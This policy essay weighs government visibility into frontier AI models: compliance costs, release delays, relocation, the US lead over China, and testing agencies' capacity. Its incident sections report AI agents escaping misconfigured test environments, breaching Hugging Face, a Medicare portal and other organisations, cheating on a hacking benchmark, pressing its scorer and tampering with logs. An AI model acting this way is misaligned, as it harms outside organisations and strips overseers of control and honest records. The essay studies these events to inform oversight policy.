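The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of federal bills, checks whether a new duty on private companies would cost them more than a statutory threshold. That threshold is $214 million for 2026, according to CBO's *H.R. 8283* (2026), an estimate for a different bill. A reporting law covering 15 companies would have to cost them an average of more than $14 million a year each to cross it.

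Industry's best-known figure is much larger. CCIA, a technology trade group, claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which the group's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general, of which it counted 131 enacted in 2025, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of reporting on a few frontier models.

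### Why size thresholds matter

Suppose visibility duties cost a company $5 million a year. That would pay for ten staff at $300,000 each, $1 million of computing for tests, and $1 million for lawyers and secure systems. This figure is deliberately high, because ten full-time staff work about 20,000 hours a year, four times the hours the Commerce Department expected the whole industry to spend.

| Yearly revenue | Share taken by a $5 million cost (illustrative) |
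|---|---|
| $65 billion | Under 0.01% |
| $500 million | 1% |
| $50 million | 10% |

The expense might force the smallest company to give up part of its research, but it would barely affect the largest. A size threshold can remove most of this problem, and the California, New York and Illinois laws already apply their heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Federal drafts have raised the size threshold further. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the June draft would have made developers with more than $500 million in revenue hire licensed outside auditors. The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced in July, would require ongoing assessment by licensed verifiers only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*,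 an article critical of the bill in the conservative newsletter Amuse on X, concedes that the bill would not make a garage lab go before a federal licensing board on its first day. The sponsors are now rewriting the bill, so these figures may change.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. Safe Superintelligence plans to sell nothing before its final product. A company like that could spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model and stay below any revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would not cover it, because a company must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A law that applied when a company exceeded either threshold would cover it without burdening companies that are small by both measures.

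Thresholds based on computing have a different weakness. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that a model trained with less computing could be more dangerous than a larger one, and recommended thresholds based on performance. But a company knows before training how much computing it plans to use, while it can measure performance only by testing. Performance thresholds could therefore make small companies pay for tests to learn that they are exempt.

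### What a 30-day wait costs

Delay could easily hurt a leading company more than paperwork would. Epoch AI combines benchmark results into an index of models' overall capability, and a leading model has typically held first place on it for about seven weeks. If the leading company waited 30 days while its closest rival released on schedule, its lead would shrink from about 49 days to 19.

The actual loss may be much smaller, because companies already test their models before release. Suppose a company needs 42 days for its own final tests. If government testers start on day 12 and take 30 days, both finish on day 42 and the release is not delayed. If the government testers start only after the company finishes, the release is delayed by 30 days. Overlapping the tests works best if engineers change the model little during those weeks, since a substantial change might force the agency to repeat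 its tests.

A delay before release hurts a company less if its competitors face the same delay, because their models still come out in the same order. A rival outside the scheme would gain an advantage, however. The company can keep using the model for its own research during the delay, so it loses sales but not necessarily progress. Customers also bear some of the loss, including those who would have used the model to find flaws in their own systems.

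In one recent case, OpenAI postponed the public release of GPT-5.6 by about two weeks in June 2026 at the government's request, according to TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*. Two weeks is a little under a third of a typical stay in first place. But the government's request was to hold back a product, and a duty to send reports would not by itself have caused the delay.

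An uncertain wait is harder to plan for than a fixed one. Executive Order 14409 does not specify what happens if testers find a national security problem. TechTarget advises companies that buy AI systems to specify in their contracts who bears the cost if a review causes a delay. In August, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) described the government's responses to new Anthropic and OpenAI models as haphazard. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) asked for the standards behind restrictions on models, arguing that clear rules would preserve the incentive to build and use trusted American models. The senators objected to unpredictability, which a short deadline and published criteria would reduce while keeping the tests.

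### Whether the rules favour large companies

Amuse on X treats a compliance department as a fixed cost that a company with $5 billion in revenue can absorb and a laboratory of 12 engineers cannot. The article also warns that if qualified assessors are scarce, a large company can keep one on retainer while a newcomer waits for months and runs out of money. It suggests that Congress require published waiting times, written reasons for rejection, and a way for developers to transfer valid evidence between assessors. These are sensible conditions for any audit system. A shortage of assessors would matter much less for notices and summaries, which need no outside assessor.

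A company must also be well funded to build a frontier model. The sponsor of SB 53 said that companies above the 10²⁶ threshold spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training their most advanced models. For a company that spends $300 million on a training run, $5 million in compliance costs adds less than 2%, even if its revenue is only $50 million and investors pay for the rest. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will reach the threshold, and compliance will take up a larger share of their spending.

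Supporters reply that the largest companies already produce most of the required material. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of SB 53, called the bill's requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". New York's legislature likewise found that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers, though not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. New York lets a developer meet the transparency-report requirement with a system card, a document companies commonly publish with a new model.

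This is a good answer to the claim that reporting would burden OpenAI or Anthropic, but a weaker one to the complaint that it favors incumbents, because a company that has just crossed the threshold may have to write all of these documents from scratch. Official templates and a one-year grace period for new entrants, covering everything except incident reports, would reduce this disadvantage.

Unpublished rules give large companies another advantage that a size threshold does not remove. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House reviewed its model-testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. Stan (2026), citing Semafor, reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that the White House mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Only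 the companies that saw the framework could plan their tests and release dates around it.

Open-source developers have particular reason to want the details. ITIF warned that the Commerce proposal might burden them disproportionately, because their projects don't fit the usual ideas of ownership and possession. It is much harder to say who possesses a model's weights when anyone can download them than when a company keeps them on its own servers.

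Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House in September to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. It did not ask the government to stop reviewing models. Publishing the framework would cost very little. The government could keep the test questions and exact capability thresholds classified and still tell a small developer how to find out whether its model is covered, how long a review takes and what happens to the files afterwards.

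## The objection from relocation and lost competitiveness

Opponents of AI regulation often warn that companies will move their research to places with less oversight, and that a country that inspects its companies' models will fall behind rivals that do not. These are separate claims. A company could move from California to Texas without weakening the United States, and American companies could lose their lead over Chinese ones even if none of them moved.

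### How a company could escape a rule

Whether moving helps a company depends on what triggers its legal duty.

| The duty applies if the company | To escape, the company would have to |
|---|---|
| sells the model in the jurisdiction | give up its customers there |
| uses the model inside the jurisdiction | keep the model away from staff and computers there |
| does any business in the jurisdiction | leave that market altogether |

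The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in Europe, wherever they have their headquarters. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes a recital that, partly to prevent circumvention, extends the Act to foreign companies whose systems produce output "intended to be used in the Union". Under these provisions, OpenAI would gain nothing by moving its research from San Francisco to Singapore if it still wanted European customers.

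The Act is less clear about models that a company only uses itself. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, explains that the Act covers supplying a system "for own use in the Union", which could include giving access to staff in a company's EU offices. On that reading, a company might avoid the Act by blocking its European staff from the model. But Pistillo considers the question open, and notes that European Commission guidelines give use "for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. The code of practice also commits its signatories to assessing serious risks while a model is still in development. The Act's coverage is therefore weakest for models that a company never intends to sell in Europe.

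New York's RAISE Act covers only models with a link to the state, but Kwon and Casper mention no such limit in California's SB 53. A company that moved its researchers from San Francisco to Austin would therefore probably still have to send California its quarterly summaries, though it might argue in court that a state cannot regulate research done entirely elsewhere.

Even a broad rule is weak if a government cannot enforce it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* reports that lawyers in Italy and South Korea have complained of having little leverage over websites hosted in the United States. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, warns that Britain's relatively small market could leave it open to regulatory flight, and argues that the EU is more likely to influence companies' behaviour worldwide. A company might leave the British market to avoid a duty it would accept to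 keep its European customers.

### Why moving is hard

Some businesses can move easily. In July 2017, American securities regulators signalled tougher enforcement against initial coin offerings, in which companies raise money by selling digital tokens. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) explains that issuers might have moved to Europe in response, because moving probably cost them little when buyers could take part from anywhere.

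A frontier AI company has much more to move. Its data centres take years to build and need enormous amounts of power and advanced chips. It could rent computing abroad, but US export controls limit where the best chips can go. Even if its investors accepted a foreign headquarters, a company that works for the Pentagon could hardly do classified work from one. The US government can also bar foreign nationals from using a company's models, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026. A laboratory abroad would be little use if its local staff could not use the company's best model.

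Staff may be the hardest part of an AI company to relocate, because researchers who refuse to move can find another employer nearby. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024) states that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California and attributes this partly to the state's universities and workforce.

Most of these obstacles make it hard to leave the United States, but not to move between states. A company can rent a data centre in Nevada while its researchers stay in San Francisco, and the same export controls apply in both places. The relocation argument is therefore stronger against a state law than a federal one, at least if the state law depends on where the model runs.

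A federal law would remove developers' reason to choose one state over another. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the House draft from June, which would require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also stop states from regulating AI model development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. If Congress replaced the state laws with weaker reporting duties, it would solve the problem of relocation between states but reduce government visibility everywhere.

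### What happened in California

The clearest warnings about relocation concerned SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the bill would have applied to any company doing business in California whose models exceeded thresholds of $100 million and 10²⁶ computing operations.

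OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. Wiener called this a "tired argument", according to Fortune (2024), because the bill would still apply to companies that served Californians. A company therefore could not have escaped the bill by changing its legal address, but his reply does not address the risk that companies would withhold models, which they could have done by giving up customers in the most populous American state.

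Because of the veto, nobody found out whether companies would leave. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is a better test of the objection to visibility because it mainly requires companies to publish documents and report to the state. In the eleven months since it took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to launch models, and no frontier developer is known to have moved its research out of California because of the law. This is evidence against an immediate exodus, but it doesn't show how companies would respond to a stricter law, and eleven months is too short to see an effect on where they build their next data centres.

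Both companies have since supported some regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and both spoke in favour of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI's 2024 letter had already argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models and had backed a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, so this was less of a reversal than it might seem.

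Their support makes it less believable that they would leave the country over a reporting duty. But a company may favour a national law partly to get rid of stricter state ones, so this support doesn't prove that they welcome every such duty. OpenAI has also continued to raise the possibility of moving over other rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's submission to a British consultation on AI and copyright, in which the company said that companies make "strategic decisions on where to train models". That warning is more plausible, because a copyright rule on training may apply only where the training takes place.

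### How large the lead is

The claim that regulation helps foreign rivals doesn't depend on companies relocating. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The Commerce Department had not completed its detailed reporting rule under that order, so the rule can hardly explain DeepSeek's progress. China's own 2023 rules require a security assessment and registration for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion, although they exempt systems not offered to the public.

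The same worry may have affected Executive Order 14409. CSIS thinks the cut in early access from 90 days to 30 was probably a compromise between officials concerned about security and others who feared that regulation would threaten the American lead over China.

The best measurements of that lead compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these comparisons give a rough idea of how far behind China is. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. When it instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag rose to six months.

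In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Its testers gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The testers also ran models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

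Newer results suggest a somewhat larger gap in hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on joint testing in July, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. In October, a summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag at six to seven months.

All of these figures may be too low. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. American companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, though Chinese companies may do the same. A government with access to unreleased American models could better estimate the lead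 that opponents of visibility want to protect.

### How much of the lead a review could use up

A developer could meet a duty to report without delaying a release, but a compulsory wait might delay it. The table is based on the worst case, in which government testing delays a release by a full month and rivals face no delay.

| Estimate of the lag | Length | Share that a one-month delay would use up |
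|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026, general ability | 4 months | 25% |
| Epoch AI, stricter comparison | 6 months | 17% |
| AISI, July 2026, hacking | 4 to 7 months | 14% to 25% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026, hacking | 6 to 7 months | 14% to 17% |

Losing a quarter of the lead would be serious, but the loss would not grow with each new model. If every American release came a month late, the lead would shrink by one month in total. It would keep shrinking only if the reviews also slowed research. Chinese companies that rely on distillation might lose some time as well. The United States would also still have the abilities of a model that its developer and government were already using.

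Paperwork would cause far less delay. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year. A reporting duty that took 20,000 hours, the deliberately high figure in the previous section, would equal 1% of their working time. Even if the researchers did all the reporting and progress slowed in proportion, the company would lose less than four days of progress a year.

### What theft or an accident could cost

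Supporters of visibility reply that theft or a serious accident could reduce the lead more than reporting would. If a rival stole the weights of the best American model, a four-month lead in that model's abilities could disappear immediately. The rival would still need chips to run the model at scale, and the American company could regain some of its lead with its next model.

Suppose theft would erase the whole four months, or about 120 days. A duty that causes a four-day delay is worthwhile on this ground alone if it reduces the chance of theft over the year by more than about three percentage points. A 30-day wait would have to reduce it by more than 25 points, which is much harder to believe. The calculation must also include any new risk of theft from the government, especially if it holds a copy of the weights.

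A company could also lose its lead after an accident, if it had to stop training to find the fault or if lawmakers responded with a ban. Safety problems can already delay a model without any government review, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Visibility protects the lead only if somebody acts on what the government learns, for example by fixing a weakness that government testers found.

If theft is the main worry, a security standard would protect the lead more directly than a reporting duty. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests requiring frontier companies to take measures against model theft. But a government would need some access to a company's systems or records to check that the company had taken them.

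## Have unreleased models already caused harm, and would visibility have helped?

Most of the dangers discussed so far are predictions, but in 2026 models that companies were training or testing did damage. AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered outside organisations' computers without permission. The known harm was to computers, websites and data rather than to people.

The table lists the best-documented cases. For Anthropic and Meta, the third column gives the date of disclosure, but the companies may have known earlier.

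| Event | Was the model unreleased? | When the company knew | When governments and the public learned | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Mostly an internal-only prototype, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | Warning signs from May; link to the breach found on 20 July | FBI reportedly before OpenAI noticed; public on 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Control of parts of Hugging Face's systems; loss of credentials, private code and some private data |
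| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | An internal agent without the usual safeguards | By 12 August | Services Australia on 10 September; public on 24 September | Access to aggregate statistics and internal file names; no sign of access to patient records |
| OpenAI agents fill a dormant German wiki with posts, by June | Not established | Reportedly weeks before September | Public on 4 September, from outside researchers | About 17,000 unwanted posts |
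| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | One internal model, plus Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | By 30 July | Public on 30 July | Entry into three organisations; malicious software ran on 15 systems |
| Meta model breaches an outside organisation | Not established | By August | Public in August | Entry into the organisation's systems |

### Faults in the test environments

Several of these models reached the internet because someone set up a test wrongly. Braddish reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing* that Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake during safety testing. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the tests dated back to April. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration and compared its case to earlier ones at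 other companies.

OpenAI described a similar failure at Irregular, a contractor that tests models' hacking ability. An OpenAI model got online through a misconfiguration, exploited a basic weakness in a website and used login details it found. Irregular had found no impact beyond the site's own data, though its audit was continuing. It also reported related incidents involving other AI companies' models in the same testing environment. An agency that received reports from several companies could notice such a shared fault sooner than any one company could.

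Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September. By 26 September, the company had notified more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It was still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data for others.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes these incidents as ranging from agents getting around access controls to "agent spam", OpenAI's name for agents posting on other people's websites. OpenAI also removed users' images from hosting sites.

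California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, citing at least 80 incidents. Inc. Russia reports that some of the incidents allegedly involved employees' personal data and that most had not previously been public. OpenAI denied that it systematically neglects safety and said that all major developers face such risks. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

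OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off. A prototype that OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents was mainly responsible for the attack. Only a few staff used the prototype, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

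OpenAI's technical report shows that staff had several chances to intervene. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on a shared software service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again using the service this way. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

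The service failed on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents found another way onto the internet, and on 11 July they entered Hugging Face's systems.

The attack began 46 days after staff first saw the behaviour, 14 days after the security alert and six days after responders discovered the takeover. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages.

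Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed.

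OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. It stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July. Most of the delay came from failing to recognise the problem, so a tighter deadline starting on 20 July would have changed little.

### METR's review

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, unpaid, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

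*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

The review also changed the explanation for the attack. OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had gone to Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR concluded that their main purpose was to learn how the scoring program worked. If so, hiding the answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack. The changed explanation is evidence for outside access, because OpenAI had the same records and initially gave a different account.

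However, OpenAI decided what the team could investigate. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked the reviewers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, and that the scope left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. So the review could explain what the agents did, but not why staff had let the tests continue after the warnings in May and June. The best public evidence about those warnings is OpenAI's own report.

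In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected to the reported limits on auditing and argued that the agents' activity had been much wider than the company first disclosed.

### Why Australia waited 84 days

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine during an internal test. When a Medicare statistics portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way around the block. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

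OpenAI told Australia about the breach 83 days after it happened on 19 June, Australian time. The dates usually given make the gap 84 days because they use the US date for the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

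The Australian government then added to the delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, Australian time, two weeks after OpenAI's notice. He criticised the delay and OpenAI's choice of inbox, but also wanted to know why government systems had not detected the agent.

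Australia had been paying attention to the danger, and on 24 July its cyber-intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published a notice about the Hugging Face case. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal five weeks earlier, but there is no sign that the Directorate knew.

The harm was small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. But until Services Australia learned of the weakness the agent had exploited, anyone else who found it could have exploited it too.

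### What each form of visibility would have changed

Prior notice would probably not have changed any of these outcomes. A government that knew OpenAI had built a persistent new prototype would not have known that the prototype's test environment leaked. Telling Australia that OpenAI's agents sometimes did research on the web would not have shown officials the flaw in their portal. At Anthropic, Meta and Irregular, even the people running the tests apparently didn't know about the faults.

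Access to the model might have helped in the Hugging Face case, but only if testers had set up an unusual test, running many copies of the prototype on impossible tasks with a shared service within reach. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test, so a government tester using the ordinary product would have seen little of this behaviour.

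Training records would have revealed more than queries to the model. When OpenAI later reviewed the records, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the training runs that produced the prototype. Resident evaluators could have seen this at the time, if they had known what to look for. OpenAI has since agreed to give METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to internal models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material.

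Outside testing also carries a risk. Irregular was an outside tester, and its environment let models reach the internet. A government laboratory could make the same mistake, especially with a model whose safeguards have been removed.

Faster incident reports could have helped most, though none of these cases clearly met the state laws' narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Suppose a law had required OpenAI to report any serious failure to contain a model. Under the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois, a report on what staff saw on 26 May would have been due on 29 May, 43 days before the Hugging Face attack. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have been due 31 days before the attack. A report on the takeover found on 5 July would have been due three days before the attack under the 72-hour limit, but a week after the attack ended under the 15-day limit.

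An agency with no power to stop the tests might have filed the report and done nothing. A reporting requirement could have had a larger effect inside OpenAI. On 27 June, on-call staff decided that the test could continue. If they had been required to prepare a report for the government, the decision might have reached someone senior enough to stop the run. But they would first have had to recognise the event as reportable, and even the company's leaders missed its importance at the time.

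In the Medicare case, a 72-hour limit starting on 12 August would have brought the notice forward by 26 days. Services Australia could have closed the hole sooner, but the agent had already read the files. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach. A report to California would not necessarily have reached Canberra either.

In the Anthropic and Meta cases, faster reports could not have undone the first breach, but an early warning from the first company to find the problem might have led the others to check their own settings.

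### Early danger or weak containment

Supporters of visibility can cite the Hugging Face attack as proof that a model can be dangerous before release. A rule that took effect on release day would never have covered the prototype. The behaviour developed during training, and the victim discovered the attack before the developer did.

But release status explains only part of what happened. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI was selling to customers, also ran code on a Hugging Face server when OpenAI tested it with reduced safeguards. Claude Opus 4.7 took part in the Anthropic breaches. The cases all involved internal use or testing, often without the safeguards that customers' versions have. A law that covered internal use, as the state laws' quarterly summaries do, would include cases that a law limited to unreleased models would miss.

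Sceptics can reply that the harm was limited and that the companies mostly disclosed it themselves. Anthropic made its breaches public, and OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations. Since several breaches began with a badly configured test, money might be better spent on containment than on paperwork for an agency.

The companies' record on disclosure is less reassuring in the wiki case. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found the posts, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The posts had stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, so the researchers suspected that employees already knew. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report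 that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, and adds that the episode fell outside the European code's reporting categories, which cover security breaches and serious harm.

Limited harm also does not show that the danger was small. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several computer clusters. They used that access to try to get a better test score, but an agent with a more destructive goal could have done far more damage with it.

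Better containment would probably have prevented more of the known harm than any report to a government, but reporting might have led to better containment. OpenAI resumed hacking tests two days after it found the takeover in July, but it blocked ExploitGym entirely once it had linked its agents to a public attack. Outside attention may explain the stronger response, though the second incident was also much more serious.

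### Evidence that would decide the matter

The most useful evidence would be a dated history of each of the 80 or more incidents in California's lawsuit, showing when an employee first saw a warning sign, who learned of it and whether a later incident exploited the same weakness. If most incidents followed a warning that staff had failed to act on, as at Hugging Face, earlier reporting would have given somebody else a chance to intervene. If the company discovered most of them only by searching old records, as with the Medicare breach, it had nothing to report at the time, and better monitoring would have helped more.

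Incident rates, measured as breaches per million agent runs, would also be useful evidence. OpenAI tightened its research environment after July. If its rate then fell sharply, and rates fell just as far at companies that reported nothing to a government, that would favour the sceptics. If breaches continued under the new controls, that would strengthen the case for outside scrutiny. The comparison would also have to account for how thoroughly each company looked for breaches, because one that searches 50 petabytes of records will find more than one that does not search.

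According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. The logs would have to include failures that companies caught in time, since those would show how often containment works.

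## Can governments understand what they are shown?

An agency that receives a model's test results, or the model itself, may not understand what it has received. How much expertise it needs depends on what it receives. An official can ask why a company continued a test after a security alert without knowing how to train a model, but finding out what a new model can do takes specialists. The specialists need money, computing power, security clearances and a version of the model that does not refuse their requests, and somebody must act on what they find.

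### Staff and money

The main testing bodies in the United States and Britain have very different resources.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | About 100 in May 2026 |
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with a loan | About £66 million ($88 million) |
| Proposed or promised | $20 million a year, in a House bill | An extra £120 million, announced in October |
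| Publication of findings | Stopped in June 2026 | Continues |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

AISI's staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes a staffing comparison that implies CAISI has about 30 people. Mint's *AI oversight* gives AISI's yearly budget, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports its extra money.

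CAISI's appropriation has stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years. The think tank IFP estimated that even a minimal version of the center's assigned tasks, running basic evaluations and writing baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the House bill, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the same hearing, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could recruit them for limited periods.

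Governments can attract some skilled people even when companies pay more. Xander Davies, who leads an AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. CAISI also has strong staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI. But the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, in April after four days, partly because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, still had an acting director in November, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried.

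The computing for a test can cost less than building the test. AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated network, but a typical successful run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Testers still need a budget for more computing, because AISI has found that raising the computing limit changes how capable a model appears.

### Who does what, and who listens

In the United States, CAISI negotiates the voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of American and foreign models. The NSA leads work on a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decides which models meet its threshold. CISA, the Treasury and NIST help design the benchmark. CISA's main job, however, is to help agencies and infrastructure operators defend their networks, so it is more likely to use a warning about a model than to produce one.

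The NSA has the clearances for this work, but outsiders can't easily judge how well it does the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. According to Edwards's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026), CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments and let experts from other agencies take part.

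CAISI's greater weakness is its lack of influence. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the administration cut off foreign access in June, but that the results apparently had little effect on the decision. No agency or company is legally required to follow the center's findings. The administration also stopped it from publishing model assessments in June, so other experts cannot check its work. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, raised the halt in publication with two senior White House officials.

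AISI has no power to compel anyone either, but its results reach people who can use them. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that the prime minister received AISI's latest findings before their publication on 1 December. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued advice based on them the same day.

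### What government testers have found

Some of the clearest successes concern safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and CAISI helped Anthropic and OpenAI strengthen their classifiers by getting past them. They used universal jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads), and requests disguised in ciphers.

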